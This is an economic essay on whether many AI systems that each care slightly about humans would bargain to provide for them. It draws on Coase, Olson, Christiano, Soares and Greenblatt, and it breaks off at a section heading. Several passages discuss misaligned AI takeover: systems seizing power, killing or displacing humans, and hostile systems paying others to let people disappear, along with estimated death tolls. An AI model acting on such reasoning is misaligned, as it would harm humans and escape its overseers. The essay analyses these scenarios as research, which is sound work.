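# Coasean bargaining among many AI systems over human welfare

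## The question and the Coase theorem

In Coasean bargaining, parties settle conflicts over resources by private negotiation. They agree on who will do what, and pay one another where that helps, without a regulator or tax office deciding for them. The practice is named after the economist Ronald Coase, whose article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gave rise to the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, parties who can bargain at no cost over well-defined rights will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start.

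Economists worked out the Coase theorem for farmers, factories and their neighbours, but it also bears on a more speculative future in which many AI systems hold most of the world's resources and none is strong enough to dictate to the rest. Each system pursues its own aims but also gives human welfare some small weight, meaning only that it would give up a little of something else for a large enough improvement in human lives, whether or not it feels anything. Humans own little and can't force the systems to act, so how they live depends on what the systems spend on them or leave unused for their sake, such as farmland, energy and a breathable atmosphere. Every system would like humans to do well, but would prefer that some other system provide the resources. The question is whether the systems could reach a bargain to share the provision among themselves.

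Part of the difficulty is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's activity brings to others without any payment between them. Factory smoke is the textbook example. If an AI system strips a valley where humans live, those humans lose, and so does every other system that wanted them to live well. Medema's review *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020) notes that Coase never used the word "externality" because he believed it implied a need for state action.

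Human welfare is also a public good for the systems that care about it. Each can enjoy it without leaving less for the others, and none can exclude another from it. When one system supports a thriving human city, all the others that wanted such a city have it too. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying what others provide. Bargainers' main tool against such problems is the side payment, a transfer from one party to another in return for an agreed action, such as leaving the valley alone.

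An outcome is efficient when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The parties are the agents who can accept or refuse the bargain's terms, and only their preferences count toward efficiency. The welfare of humans who have nothing to bargain with therefore counts only to the extent that the AI systems care about it.

### A thousand systems with one unit each

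The research group Forethought illustrates the problem with a small arithmetic model in an appendix to *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). In the model, a thousand people each value spending on a shared good at 1% of the same spending on themselves. Replacing the people with AI systems and the shared good with human welfare gives the thousand-system example.

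Each of 1,000 AI systems has one unit of resources. It can spend the unit on itself or on humans. If *x* is what a system spends on itself and *g* is what all the systems together spend on humans, the system's utility (the number that ranks outcomes by how much it prefers them) is

*u* = *x* + 0.01 *g*

When nobody gives, each system spends its unit on itself and has a utility of 1. The table shows how much one system's utility changes from that baseline.

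| What the system does | What the other 999 do | Change in its utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its unit | Keep theirs | −0.99 |
| Gives its unit | Give theirs | +9 |
| Keeps its unit | Give theirs | +9.99 |
| Keeps its unit | Keep theirs | 0 |

If only one system gives its unit, it loses 0.99 on net, because it values one unit of human welfare provision at 0.01. If all give, humans receive 1,000 units, which are worth 10 to each system, so each nets 9 after subtracting the unit it gave. A system that keeps its unit while the other 999 give gains 9.99 from their gifts and still has its own unit.

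Keeping the unit therefore beats giving it by 0.99, whatever the other systems do. With *k* givers, a giver nets 0.01*k* − 1 and a keeper nets 0.01*k*, so givers break even when there are 100 of them. A group of 101 could sign a deal among themselves and each gain 0.01, while each of the 899 systems outside would gain 1.01 without giving anything. Yet withholding a unit saves its owner 1 but reduces the thousand systems' total benefit by 10. If each system decides separately, all thousand spend nothing on humans, even though they would all prefer the joint result.

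This does not depend on the exact 1% figure. With a thousand systems, a deal among all of them benefits each one as long as each gives human welfare a weight above one in a thousand. Without a deal, a system gives only if its weight exceeds 1, meaning it values a unit spent on humans more than a unit spent on itself. Between those two thresholds, every system would gain from a deal, but none gives without one. The upper threshold equals the lower one multiplied by the number of systems, so larger populations increase the possible gains but do not change the temptation to free ride.

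### The straying cattle

Coase's own case had two parties, a confectioner and the doctor next door, who was disturbed by the confectioner's machinery. Coase was writing against a tradition that he traced to the economist A. C. Pigou, whose followers would make a harmful business liable for the damage, tax it, or move it elsewhere. He objected that such harm is reciprocal, since silencing the machinery to protect the doctor would harm the confectioner. The sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm, and identifying it requires comparing what each side would lose.

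Coase then supposed that a cattle-raiser and a farmer work neighbouring land with no fence between them. The farmer's crop sells for $1 a ton, and a larger herd damages more of it.

| Steers in the herd | Yearly crop loss | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose first that the law makes the cattle-raiser liable. A third steer adds $3 to what he owes the farmer, so he buys it only if the extra meat brings in more than $3 after his other costs.

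If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer bears the damage. The farmer will pay up to $3 to have a herd of three reduced to two, up to $5 to have it reduced to one, and up to $6 to have no cattle at all. A cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer turns down the farmer's $3. Refusing $3 costs him as much as paying $3 in damages, so he makes the same choice as when he was liable.

Suppose the third steer would bring the cattle-raiser $2. He would leave it out of the herd under either rule. If liable, he would owe $3 in damages to earn $2; if not liable, he would accept $2.50 from the farmer to do without it, which would leave both better off. If the steer would instead bring him $4, he would keep it under either rule. If liable, he would pay the $3 and have $1 left; if not liable, he would refuse the farmer's offer, which could not sensibly exceed $3. The liability rule determines who pays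 whom but does not change the number of steers.

Bargaining can also find solutions that a simple rule of compensation would miss. A fence costs $9 a year in the example, so a cattle-raiser who is liable and wants four steers will put one up rather than pay for $10 of crops. Another solution is to leave some land unplanted. Suppose the crop on a strip of land sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, leaving the farmer $2. If cattle destroy $3 of that crop and the cattle-raiser must pay for it, he would rather pay the farmer any amount under $3 not to plant the strip, and the farmer would accept any amount over $2. Coase left the exact price to how shrewdly the two men bargain, since it affects how much money each ends up with but not how the land is used.

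In the AI case, suppose one system could earn 3 units by mining a valley, and the humans who live there enjoy welfare worth one unit of spending, so that each of the thousand systems values their survival at 0.01. The miner would net 2.99 from the mine, and the other 999 systems would lose a total of 9.99. If the miner has the right to dig, any payment between 2.99 and 9.99 for stopping would leave both the miner and the others, as a group, better off. If the others have the right to keep the valley intact, the miner would have to offer them 9.99 for permission, which is more than the mine is worth to it. If the bargain is made, the valley survives under either rule, just as the herd in Coase's example stays the same size under either rule. But Coase's example had one farmer, whereas here 999 systems share the farmer's role, and each would prefer that the other 998 pay.

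### What the theorem claims and what it needs

Coase drew two conclusions from the cattle example. Medema calls them the efficiency claim, that the parties end up using resources efficiently, and the invariance claim, that they end up using resources the same way whoever holds the rights at the start. People who cite the theorem often mean only the efficiency claim. In their encyclopedia survey *The Coase Theorem* (1998), Medema and Zerbe call this the weak version of the theorem. Their strong version also includes the invariance claim.

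Coase did not propose a theorem. His colleague George Stigler coined the name in 1966, in the third edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price*, where he stated the theorem as "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". This means that the cost to the party that decides on an activity will match the cost to everyone. Stigler had been present when Coase defended the argument to about twenty sceptical Chicago economists at the home of Aaron Director, who edited the journal that published the article. He later recalled a vote of twenty to one for Pigou at the start and twenty-one to none for Coase at the end. Medema reports that no vote took place, though Coase thought the story conveyed the mood of the evening.

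Since then, economists and lawyers have produced dozens of statements of the theorem, many inconsistent with one another, but no generally accepted formal proof. After reviewing the attempted refutations, Medema settles on a version he considers logically valid: if the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will allocate resources efficiently no matter who holds the rights to those resources at the start. Transaction costs are the costs of finding parties, negotiating, writing terms, monitoring and enforcing.

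Invariance requires two further conditions. Roughly, a party's wealth must not change how much it wants the thing at issue relative to other goods, and no party may be too poor to offer what the thing is worth to it. The second condition matters a good deal for humans. A farmer who holds the right to an undamaged crop can refuse $2 for it. If he loses both the right and his savings, he cannot offer $3 to protect the crop, even though he values it as much as before. The cattle then eat the crop, and the outcome still counts as efficient.

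The Coase theorem depends more on rights than its short statement suggests. Coase held that without an initial assignment of rights the parties would have nothing to trade. His critics added that it matters who may acquire a right. If anyone who sets up next to a ranch can claim compensation, new claimants will keep arriving. They have nothing to gain by moving in if they must buy the land from a current owner, because its price already includes the expected payments. Extortion raises a similar worry. Stanislaw Wellisz, an early critic, remarked that Coase had opened up splendid business prospects for anybody whose activity was "sufficiently annoying to someone else". Coase had excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in a 1959 article, but he left the qualification out in 1960. Medema answers both objections by arguing that rights must be complete and held by a closed group, which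 outsiders can join only by purchase.

Of the objections to the theorem, free riding is the most relevant to the thousand systems. Suppose one factory's smoke troubles many neighbours. If one neighbour pays the factory to emit less, all of them breathe cleaner air, so each does best to let the others pay, and their offers add up to too little. Medema cites and agrees with the economists Sandeep Baliga and Eric Maskin, who conclude that the theorem requires excludability, the power to keep non-payers from benefiting. The theorem's defenders reply that complete rights would include this power. They also argue that a party that holds back to free ride creates "voluntary transaction costs", which the assumption of zero transaction costs already rules out.

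Neither reply helps much in the case of human welfare. Forethought describes goods of this kind as entirely non-excludable. Once humans are flourishing, every system that wanted them to flourish has what it wanted, and no owner can withhold it from those that did not pay. The phrase "voluntary transaction costs" protects the theorem by widening its assumption. If "zero transaction costs" means that no party ever holds back, the theorem is close to true by definition, as critics have complained since the 1960s. If it means that talking, drafting and checking cost nothing, AI systems might achieve this, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree to pay. Much of the disagreement over Coasean hopes for AI arises because writers use "zero transaction costs" in these different senses.

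A separate difficulty is that a bargain among more than two parties may have no stable outcome. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen give an example, retold by Medema, in which factories A and B pollute a third firm, C. Alone, A earns $3,000, B $8,000 and C $24,000. A and B together can make $15,000, A and C $31,000, B and C $36,000, and all three $40,000, the highest total. Suppose A and B have the right to pollute. A stable three-way deal would have to give each pair at least what that pair could make by itself. Those three amounts add up to $82,000 and count every firm twice, so satisfying them all would take $41,000, which is $1,000 more than the three firms can make together. However they split the $40,000, some pair can do better by leaving, and if bargaining costs nothing, the firms may go on abandoning deals forever. If C holds the rights instead, the three-way deal goes through.

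How much this weakens the theorem is debatable. One later analysis found that the theorem still holds in five-sixths of cases if all payoffs are equally likely. Coase answered that the firms would see that the joint deal was better or sign binding contracts with penalty clauses. Medema gives the most weight to a different reply, that the instability arises because A and B gain by merging, and firms in a world without transaction costs would have merged already. Coase's answer about binding contracts assumes that someone can enforce them.

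### Coase's useful fiction

After working through his cases, Coase called the assumption of zero transaction costs "very unrealistic" and listed what it leaves out: finding whom one wishes to deal with, telling them so and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Coase wrote that when these steps cost more than a deal would gain, there will be no deal, and the initial assignment of rights then affects how well resources are used.

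Coase also considered alternatives to bargaining. A firm that owns all the affected land can replace a series of bargains with one administrative decision. A government can go further and decree what people must do, so Coase called it a kind of "super-firm". Firms and governments have costs too, and Coase wanted economists to compare the real costs of markets, firms and governments case by case, including the option of doing nothing. The negotiation result fills 14 of the article's 44 pages. Medema describes it as a useful fiction, meant to show that Pigou's taxes would also be unnecessary in the frictionless world economists then liked to analyse. Coase soon came to call the study of that world "blackboard economics".

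An optimist about AI can accept all of this and reply that technology may make real bargaining more like the costless bargaining in the theorem. That reply has some force against the transaction costs Coase listed, but less against free riding, which he did not list and which could not have arisen in his example of one farmer and one cattle-raiser.

### From poverty relief to moral public goods

The idea that caring about others can itself create a public good is nearly as old as Coase's article. Milton Friedman set it out in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). "I am distressed by the sight of poverty; I am benefited by its alleviation", he wrote, adding that he benefits just as much when someone else pays. People might therefore all be willing to contribute to poverty relief if everyone else did, but not to give as much without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could provide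 it in small communities, but that this was much harder in large, impersonal ones. Forethought, which quotes the passage, knows of no earlier statement of the idea. It names *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, a 1969 paper by Harold Hochman and James Rodgers, among the work that developed the idea.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Moral public goods* (2020), illustrated the idea with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin does 10,000 times more good for a peasant than for a noble. But a noble gives any one peasant a millionth of the weight he gives himself, so he values a coin given away at a hundredth of a coin kept, and no noble gives. If all the nobles are taxed, however, the peasants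 receive a thousand coins for each coin he pays, and he values those as much as ten coins kept. Each noble therefore supports a steep income tax, and prefers higher rates until the nobles' total income has fallen to about that of the peasants.

These numbers match the thousand-system example, which has a thousand parties, a weight of 1%, and a return of ten for one if everybody contributes. The two problems are identical at the first coin. After that, the nobles' ratio changes because the peasants grow richer and need the next coin less, while the systems' ratio stays fixed.

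A moral public good is a public good that parties value because they want it to exist, not because they use it. Forethought's other examples include animal welfare, scientific inquiry and the prevention of human extinction, though people may have a personal stake in some of these too. In the essay's far-future example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values a galaxy full of simulations of himself a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to a good that everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. If all of them choose the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, which by his own standards is a thousand times better than one galaxy of simulations of himself.

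In the AI version, the systems take the nobles' place and humans take the peasants'. Each system wants humans to live well and is satisfied whoever pays, whereas it wants chips or electricity for its own use. Christiano concluded from his kingdom example that compulsion is part of what makes state aid to the hungry work, and that private donations would not simply replace it. The thousand systems have the nobles' preferences but, by assumption, no king, so whatever they do for humans they must do by agreement.

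### The optimistic argument

Forethought initially had some hope that voluntary agreements would be enough, since a deal is in everyone's collective interest and superintelligent AI could remove many of the obstacles to such deals today. It ended up sceptical, and its essay describes free riding as "surprisingly hard to escape". Applied to AI systems and humans, the hopeful view is that many systems that each care slightly about humans will strike a bargain that provides for human welfare. This view rests on five premises.

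1. Combined concern exceeds the cost. Added together, the value that the systems place on human welfare is greater than what they would have to give up for it. In the thousand-system example each unit spent on humans is worth 10 to the systems as a group and costs 1.

2. Negotiation costs vanish. AI systems can find one another, exchange offers, write terms and check compliance so cheaply that none of this stands in the way of a worthwhile deal.

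3. Every system takes part. No system stays out in order to benefit from what the others agree, although in the example each would be 0.99 better off if it could do so without upsetting the deal.

4. Values are known. Each system's weight on human welfare is visible to the rest, so that a system which cares at 1% cannot pass itself off as one that cares at zero and has no reason to pay.

5. Rights are defined and enforced. It is settled which system owns what, no system can simply seize another's unit, and a system that has promised to give can be held to its promise.

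## Whether an efficient deal would provide for humans

Even a perfectly efficient bargain could leave humans with nothing. If the systems agree to flood a valley, the loss to the people living there affects the agreement only to the extent that some system gives it weight. Humans with nothing to withhold may benefit from the deal or be harmed by it, but they have no say in its terms.

The first premise of the optimistic argument, that combined concern exceeds the cost, therefore has to hold before it matters how well the systems negotiate. The threshold of one in a thousand, which applied to a thousand systems, is one case of an exact test for any number of systems with linear preferences. Let *n* be the number of systems and *w* the weight each gives to a unit spent on humans, compared with a unit spent on itself. Moving one unit from a system's own use to humans costs that system 1 and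 brings every system, the payer included, a benefit of *w*. The benefits add up to *nw*, so provision can be efficient only if

*nw* > 1

When *nw* is above 1, the systems can split the cost equally, and each gains because it pays 1/*n* for something worth *w* to it. When *nw* is below 1, no division of the cost makes everyone better off. If the systems were already spending on humans, they could all gain by stopping and sharing the savings.

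In the thousand-system example, *nw* is 10. With 50 systems at the same 1%, it is 0.5. Suppose each of the 50 is already giving its unit. Each gets a benefit of 0.5 from the 50 units that humans receive, but would get 1 if the programme ended and it kept its own unit. All 50 would vote to end the programme, and in the efficient outcome humans receive nothing. Better bargaining would leave humans worse off here, because the systems could more easily agree to end the programme.

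The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats cleaner air as a collective good for a group if the group, or some part of it, would rather have everyone pay than go without. By that definition, human welfare is a collective good for a thousand systems but not for 50, even though each system cares about it equally in both cases. If the weights differ between systems, their sum replaces *nw*. This is a simple case of the economist Paul Samuelson's 1950s rule for public goods, which says that the last unit should be worth at least as much to all its consumers together as it costs.

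Passing the test does not settle how much humans get. Suppose that 950 of the thousand systems have given their units to humans and 50 have not. The 50 would lose if they all gave, because each would give up 1 unit and value the 50 extra units for humans at only 0.5. The other 950 have nothing left to offer them in exchange. This outcome is therefore also efficient, and humans end up with 950 units instead of 1,000.

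Humans might also lose out to another goal that the systems share. Suppose each system gives new mathematics a weight of 2% and human welfare a weight of 1%. A unit spent on mathematics is then worth 20 to the group and a unit spent on humans is worth 10, so an efficient deal puts everything into mathematics. Forethought raises a similar worry about people. A nationalist who values the good of the nation 100 times as much as a good that all 10 billion people share would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with the whole world.

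### Forethought's spending model

Forethought also built a fuller model to see how the number of holders affects spending on a shared good. The model is about future people dividing up the world's wealth, and it applies to AI systems only by analogy. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food, shelter and personal luxuries, where each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The term *y* is what the person spends on private projects that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves. The term *g* is what everybody together spends on a good they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing lives. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and a unit of anything costs $1.

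| Who holds the wealth | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The figures come from comparing what one more dollar adds in each use. A dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 once a person has spent $400. After that, a dollar adds more when spent on private projects, and the amount it adds there never falls. A single owner of everything therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. Ten billion people with $10,000 each do the same, spending a total of $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on projects. None of them spends anything on the shared good, since a dollar spent on it adds only 0.000000000005.

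If all 10 billion people coordinate, then for each dollar one person gives, every other person gives a dollar too. Together these dollars buy $10 billion of the shared good, which adds 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of private projects. People now each spend $100 on basics, the point where one more dollar of basics would also add 0.05, and put the remaining $99 trillion into the shared good.

The condition *nw* > 1 also applies here. Each person values private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so the shared good gets nothing unless at least 5 billion people take part. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible for future people, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. It recommends spreading power widely, provided people can coordinate, for instance through taxes.

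Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems, and even counting them is hard. Ten thousand copies of one model with the same goals would count as a single system, because each would value the others' spending as much as its own. If a handful of companies' models end up with most of the world's resources, *n* could be closer to five than to a thousand. With five systems, each would need to weight human welfare at more than 20% before a linear deal provided anything for humans.

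### How the result depends on preferences

Much of this depends on whether preferences are linear, meaning that the thousandth unit of a thing is worth as much as the first. Forethought considers linear preferences reasonably likely among the very rich. Once people have enough of the things that lose their appeal, they spend the rest on what they still want without limit. People with linear preferences may also come to control more resources, because they are more willing to take risky bets with large payoffs. But Forethought tried other kinds of preference and found that some change the result.

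People today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their budget to good causes, and they rarely give more on learning that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar. If everyone spends this way, the total given does not depend on whether a deal makes each contribution do more good, or on how many people hold the wealth. If the thousand systems each set aside a fixed 1% of their resources for humans, humans would receive 10 units with or without a bargain. That is far less than the 1,000 units of the linear deal, but more than the zero that linear systems give without one.

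Preferences that a system can fully satisfy help humans more. Forethought's example is

*u* = min(1, *x*) + *kg*, with *k* between 0 and 1

A system with this utility wants only one unit for itself. Suppose total resources are 1,000 units and *k* is 1%. If one system holds everything, it spends 1 unit on itself and 999 on the shared good. If 50 systems hold 20 units each, each first spends 1 unit on itself, and the shared good receives 950. A single owner gives more than many owners do in this example, even when the many can coordinate. But 50 linear systems would give nothing at the same weight. For humans, it may matter more whether the systems' other wants have a limit than whether the systems can strike deals.

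Preferences whose returns shrink without ever reaching zero lie between these cases. Suppose an owner's utility is √*x* + 0.01*g*, where *x* is what it keeps and *g* is the total given by all owners, and there are 10,000 units in all. A single owner keeps 2,500 and gives 7,500, because beyond 2,500 another unit for itself adds less than 0.01. If ten owners hold 1,000 units each and do not coordinate, they give nothing, since each holds less than 2,500. If they do coordinate, the other nine match each unit an owner gives, so they keep only 25 each and give 9,750 in total. Forethought proves the same ordering for a family of such functions: many coordinated owners give most, a single owner gives less, and many uncoordinated owners give least. So having many systems is better for humans than having one only if the systems reach a deal, and worse if they fail to.

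### When one system pays for everyone

Concern for humans might also be strong for the first units and weak after that. Suppose that each of the thousand systems values the first unit spent on humans at 1.5, because it keeps them alive, and every later unit at 0.01. If no other system has provided the first unit, a system gains 0.5 by providing it alone, so no bargain is needed.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain from providing the good even if it bore the whole cost. Olson explains in *collective action* (2008) that the member who wants the good most buys it until one more unit is no longer worth the price to that member. The others receive the same amount for free and have no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances and international organisations. Among AI systems,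 the exploited party would be the one that cares most about humans. That need not harm humans in itself, but they get less than they could because that system stops paying once another unit isn't worth the price to it alone. In the example, they get 1 unit, while a deal among all the systems would have given them 1,000.

How much a single AI system could achieve by offering the others resources to spare humans depends on how much they would lose by doing so. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The main loss from sparing them is delay, since heavy industry would have to grow more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and Christiano thought this delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan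 Greenblatt gave similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thought that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems will eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers, might take about a trillionth.

In the thousand-system example, a billionth of the total is a millionth of one system's unit. A system willing to give up more than that for human survival as a whole could supply all the resources needed on its own. Under the linear preferences of the running example, no system would do this, however little was needed, because a millionth of a unit spent on humans is worth only a hundred-millionth of a unit to the system that gives it up. The fact that survival takes so little therefore helps humans only if some system values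 their survival in particular, out of proportion to the resources it takes.

Survival can also fall far short of living well. Greenblatt notes that a system with a very small motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and upload them. A system providing for humans alone would choose whatever arrangement satisfied its concern with the fewest resources. Open country, freedom to develop and a share in the future would take more resources, and humans would again depend on an agreement among many systems to get them.

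Having many systems also creates a problem that one system can't solve with its own resources. It can feed people in a shelter, but it can't keep the air breathable while the others heat the planet. Redwood Research lists an industrial race among AI systems as a case where small motivations would fail. The systems lose almost nothing if they all wait a month, but one that waits alone may lose much of its share to faster rivals. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because a side that moved a few days faster could win a much larger share of the total.

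Greenblatt gave rough odds, assuming that misaligned AI systems, ones acting against their developers' intentions, have already seized effectively all power. He thought it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or from trades with other beings who care about humans. He gave a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is about 70%. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from other causes, he expected about half of all living people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. These are guesses from what he called "pretty low-effort notes". A commenter on the post put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Levin objected in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans would fight back, and he expected either relatively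 few deaths or extinction.

### Would AI systems care, and about what?

Soares explained in his post why an AI system with no concern for humans would kill them. The living world contains energy the system could use, and people would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect the light. Humans might also build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Soares answered the objection that AI systems would surely care about humans a tiny bit by saying that getting them to do so is almost as hard as fully aligning them with human values.

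Christiano objected that this skips the deciding question, which is whether AI systems have even a very weak preference for or against human survival. If sparing humans takes a billionth of total resources or less, such a preference would settle what happens. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend far more than that on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods whose existence they doubt. He expected AI systems' preferences to be similarly messy. Given the evidence he knew of, he could see the chance that they care a little about humans being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

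Christiano also argues from the example of humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, who give well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Given that one example, he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. The argument has some force, but a single example is weak evidence about minds produced by a very different process. Christiano also accepts that long training in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

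In his reply, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI system would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He doubted that this would help actual humans, since the system might replace them with a version that suits it better. Similarly, people who decide to preserve nature might alter it deeply to stop wild animals from suffering.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish a system that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might set aside a small good place for humans, while the second could spend the same resources on something humans would hate. They imagine a system that wants "free people getting what they want" and grants every wish within a fixed energy budget, until somebody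 wishes for the end of humanity. In a second example, the system fixes the moral standards of the 2020s forever. In a third, it counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.

Christiano replies that most people who try to help someone and find the help unwelcome will try something else. He argues that respecting what others want usually includes leaving them room to decide for themselves, and that a system need not solve all of moral philosophy to see that humans don't want to die. In response, Soares came to give somewhat more credence to a future in which an AI system keeps humans and warps them to its taste, though he still would not call that future good.

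The disagreement about content affects whether *nw* > 1 holds, because the condition adds up only weights on the same good. If the thousand systems split evenly among ten incompatible ideas of a good human life, each idea has 100 supporters at 1%, and its *nw* is exactly 1. A deal then produces no gains, even though every system cares about humans as much as before. Systems that learned from similar data might well agree, in which case their weights would add up. But they could agree on a mistaken idea of human welfare, and an efficient deal would then put a thousand units toward it. Forethought warns that the goods people coordinate on could turn out to be worthless or bad. For humans who depend on the systems' concern, a shared error could be worse than indifference.

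### Systems that want humans gone

Efficiency is judged by the systems' preferences as they are, including hostile ones. A system that would rather have no humans around has a negative weight, which is added to the others.

Suppose that 900 systems value human welfare at the usual 1% and the other 100 at −8%. The friendly weights add up to 9 and the hostile ones to −8, so the total is 1 and the systems would gain nothing overall from a deal to provide for humans. If the hostile systems' value is −10% instead, the total is −1, and human welfare is a net loss to the systems even when it uses up nothing they want. For example, suppose some people live on barren land and their welfare is equivalent to one unit of spending. Their disappearance would be worth 10 to the hostile systems and would cost the friendly ones 9. If the hostile systems paid the friendly ones 9.5 to let it happen, both groups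 would be better off by their own standards than if they left the people alone, so the efficient outcome is that the humans disappear.

Free riding would hamper the hostile systems too, since each would want the others to make the payment. But this protects humans only weakly, because providing for them on a large scale takes the resources of many systems, while a single strong system might be able to kill them unless others stopped it.

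Greenblatt thinks that active hostility is unlikely. AI training involves humans so heavily that a system could end up with some strange preference about them, but on reflection it would probably settle on aims less tied to the people who happen to be alive. He estimates an 8% chance that hostility causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction, again assuming a takeover. Christiano's list of possible reasons includes systems that don't like humans very much and systems that want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. A system that doesn't dislike humans could also threaten them to get something in return for stopping, and whether it could do this depends on how the systems enforce rights.

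### The comparison with farmed animals

Humans already have a similar relationship with the animals they farm. Many people care somewhat about hens and pigs, and Forethought gives an end to factory farming as an example of a moral public good. But the animals take no part in any bargain, so when a shopper and a farmer agree on the price of eggs, the hen's discomfort affects the deal only if one of them minds it enough to pay for a better cage. A shopper who would pay more for eggs if everyone else did may still buy the cheap ones, because one purchase barely affects how farmers keep hens.

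Usefulness protects some animals better than sympathy does. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which humans could wipe out but have reason to protect because they pollinate crops. This protection lasts as long as the service does. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically when the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around. He expects the number of cows to drop too if people learn to grow meat without them. Humans might be useful to AI systems for a time, but afterwards they would depend on being liked, as many horses do.

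It is hard to say how much this evidence counts against the first premise. Factory farming could persist because people's combined concern for animals is worth less to them than cheap meat. In that case the farming is efficient in the economist's sense, and better bargaining would not end it. Or their combined concern could outweigh the value of cheap meat, but free riding keeps them from acting on it. The animals' condition looks the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right. The comparison is also imperfect because people farm animals to eat them, while AI systems that had no use for humans would be more likely to neglect or displace them than to farm them. Even so, factory farming is a large, real case in which slight but widespread concern among a far more powerful group has not been enough to protect the weaker one.

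### If humans keep property

Humans who own something the systems want, and can refuse to give it up, are parties to the bargain, so their preferences count directly toward efficiency. In the earlier example, the 50 systems' combined concern for humans is too small for any deal. If the humans in that example own 5 units of resources, they spend them on themselves. No voluntary agreement can take these units against their will, and an outcome in which the humans keep them is efficient, because taking them would leave the humans worse off.

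The outcome in which the systems own everything and humans receive nothing is also efficient. Even costless bargaining would not get humans the 5 units, because humans who start with nothing have nothing to offer for them and the systems do not care enough to hand them over. Coase's invariance claim fails here for the same reason the farmer without savings could not protect his crop, so how humans live depends on who owns what when the bargaining starts.

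Ownership also changes what a bargain can do for humans. In the valley example, one system could mine the land for 3 units, and humans enjoy welfare there worth 1 unit. Without rights, they depend on the other 999 systems to pay the miner to stop. If they own the valley, they can sell it for 2 units and move, which leaves them better off and the miner with 1 unit of profit. The free-rider problem does not arise because the humans pay for their welfare with their own property, so no other system has to contribute.

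Once machines can do the same work for less, human labour would protect people less than owning land or energy would. Property helps only while the AI systems respect it. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable system would stop trading with humans once it could take them apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms. Before then, a modest amount of property could do more for humans than a small weight in the preferences of 50 systems, because humans would decide for themselves how to use it.

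## What cheap AI negotiation does to transaction costs

AI systems still have to reach a deal to provide for humans, even when it would benefit all of them. The optimistic argument's second premise is that AI lowers the transaction costs of negotiating so much that they never prevent a worthwhile deal. How plausible this is depends partly on what counts as a transaction cost.

### Two meanings of "transaction costs"

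In the narrow sense, transaction costs are what parties spend on dealing with one another, from finding each other to enforcing the agreement, and these costs could in principle be added up. In the broad sense, a transaction cost is anything that stops parties from making a deal that would benefit them all. The broad sense also covers parties lying about what they want, demanding too large a share, or staying out because others will pay.

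The broad sense of "transaction cost", like the phrase "voluntary transaction costs", makes the Coase theorem true by definition. No failed deal could count against the theorem, because a defender could always conclude that some transaction cost had blocked the deal.

*Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997) shows how bargaining costs can block a deal even when the gains from it would more than cover them. Undergraduate textbooks had promised an efficient outcome whenever the gains exceed the costs, which implies that firms leave a good contract unwritten only when the costs are too high relative to the gains. Anderlini and Felli reject that explanation.

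An optimist's burden of proof depends on the meaning of "transaction costs". Even if messages and lawyers were free, a system in the thousand-system example would still gain 0.99 by keeping its unit. In the broad sense, that 0.99 is itself a transaction cost, so the premise would already include full participation, known values and enforceable rights. Evidence that computers make messages cheap would then support only a small part of that premise.

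### Krier's bargaining agents

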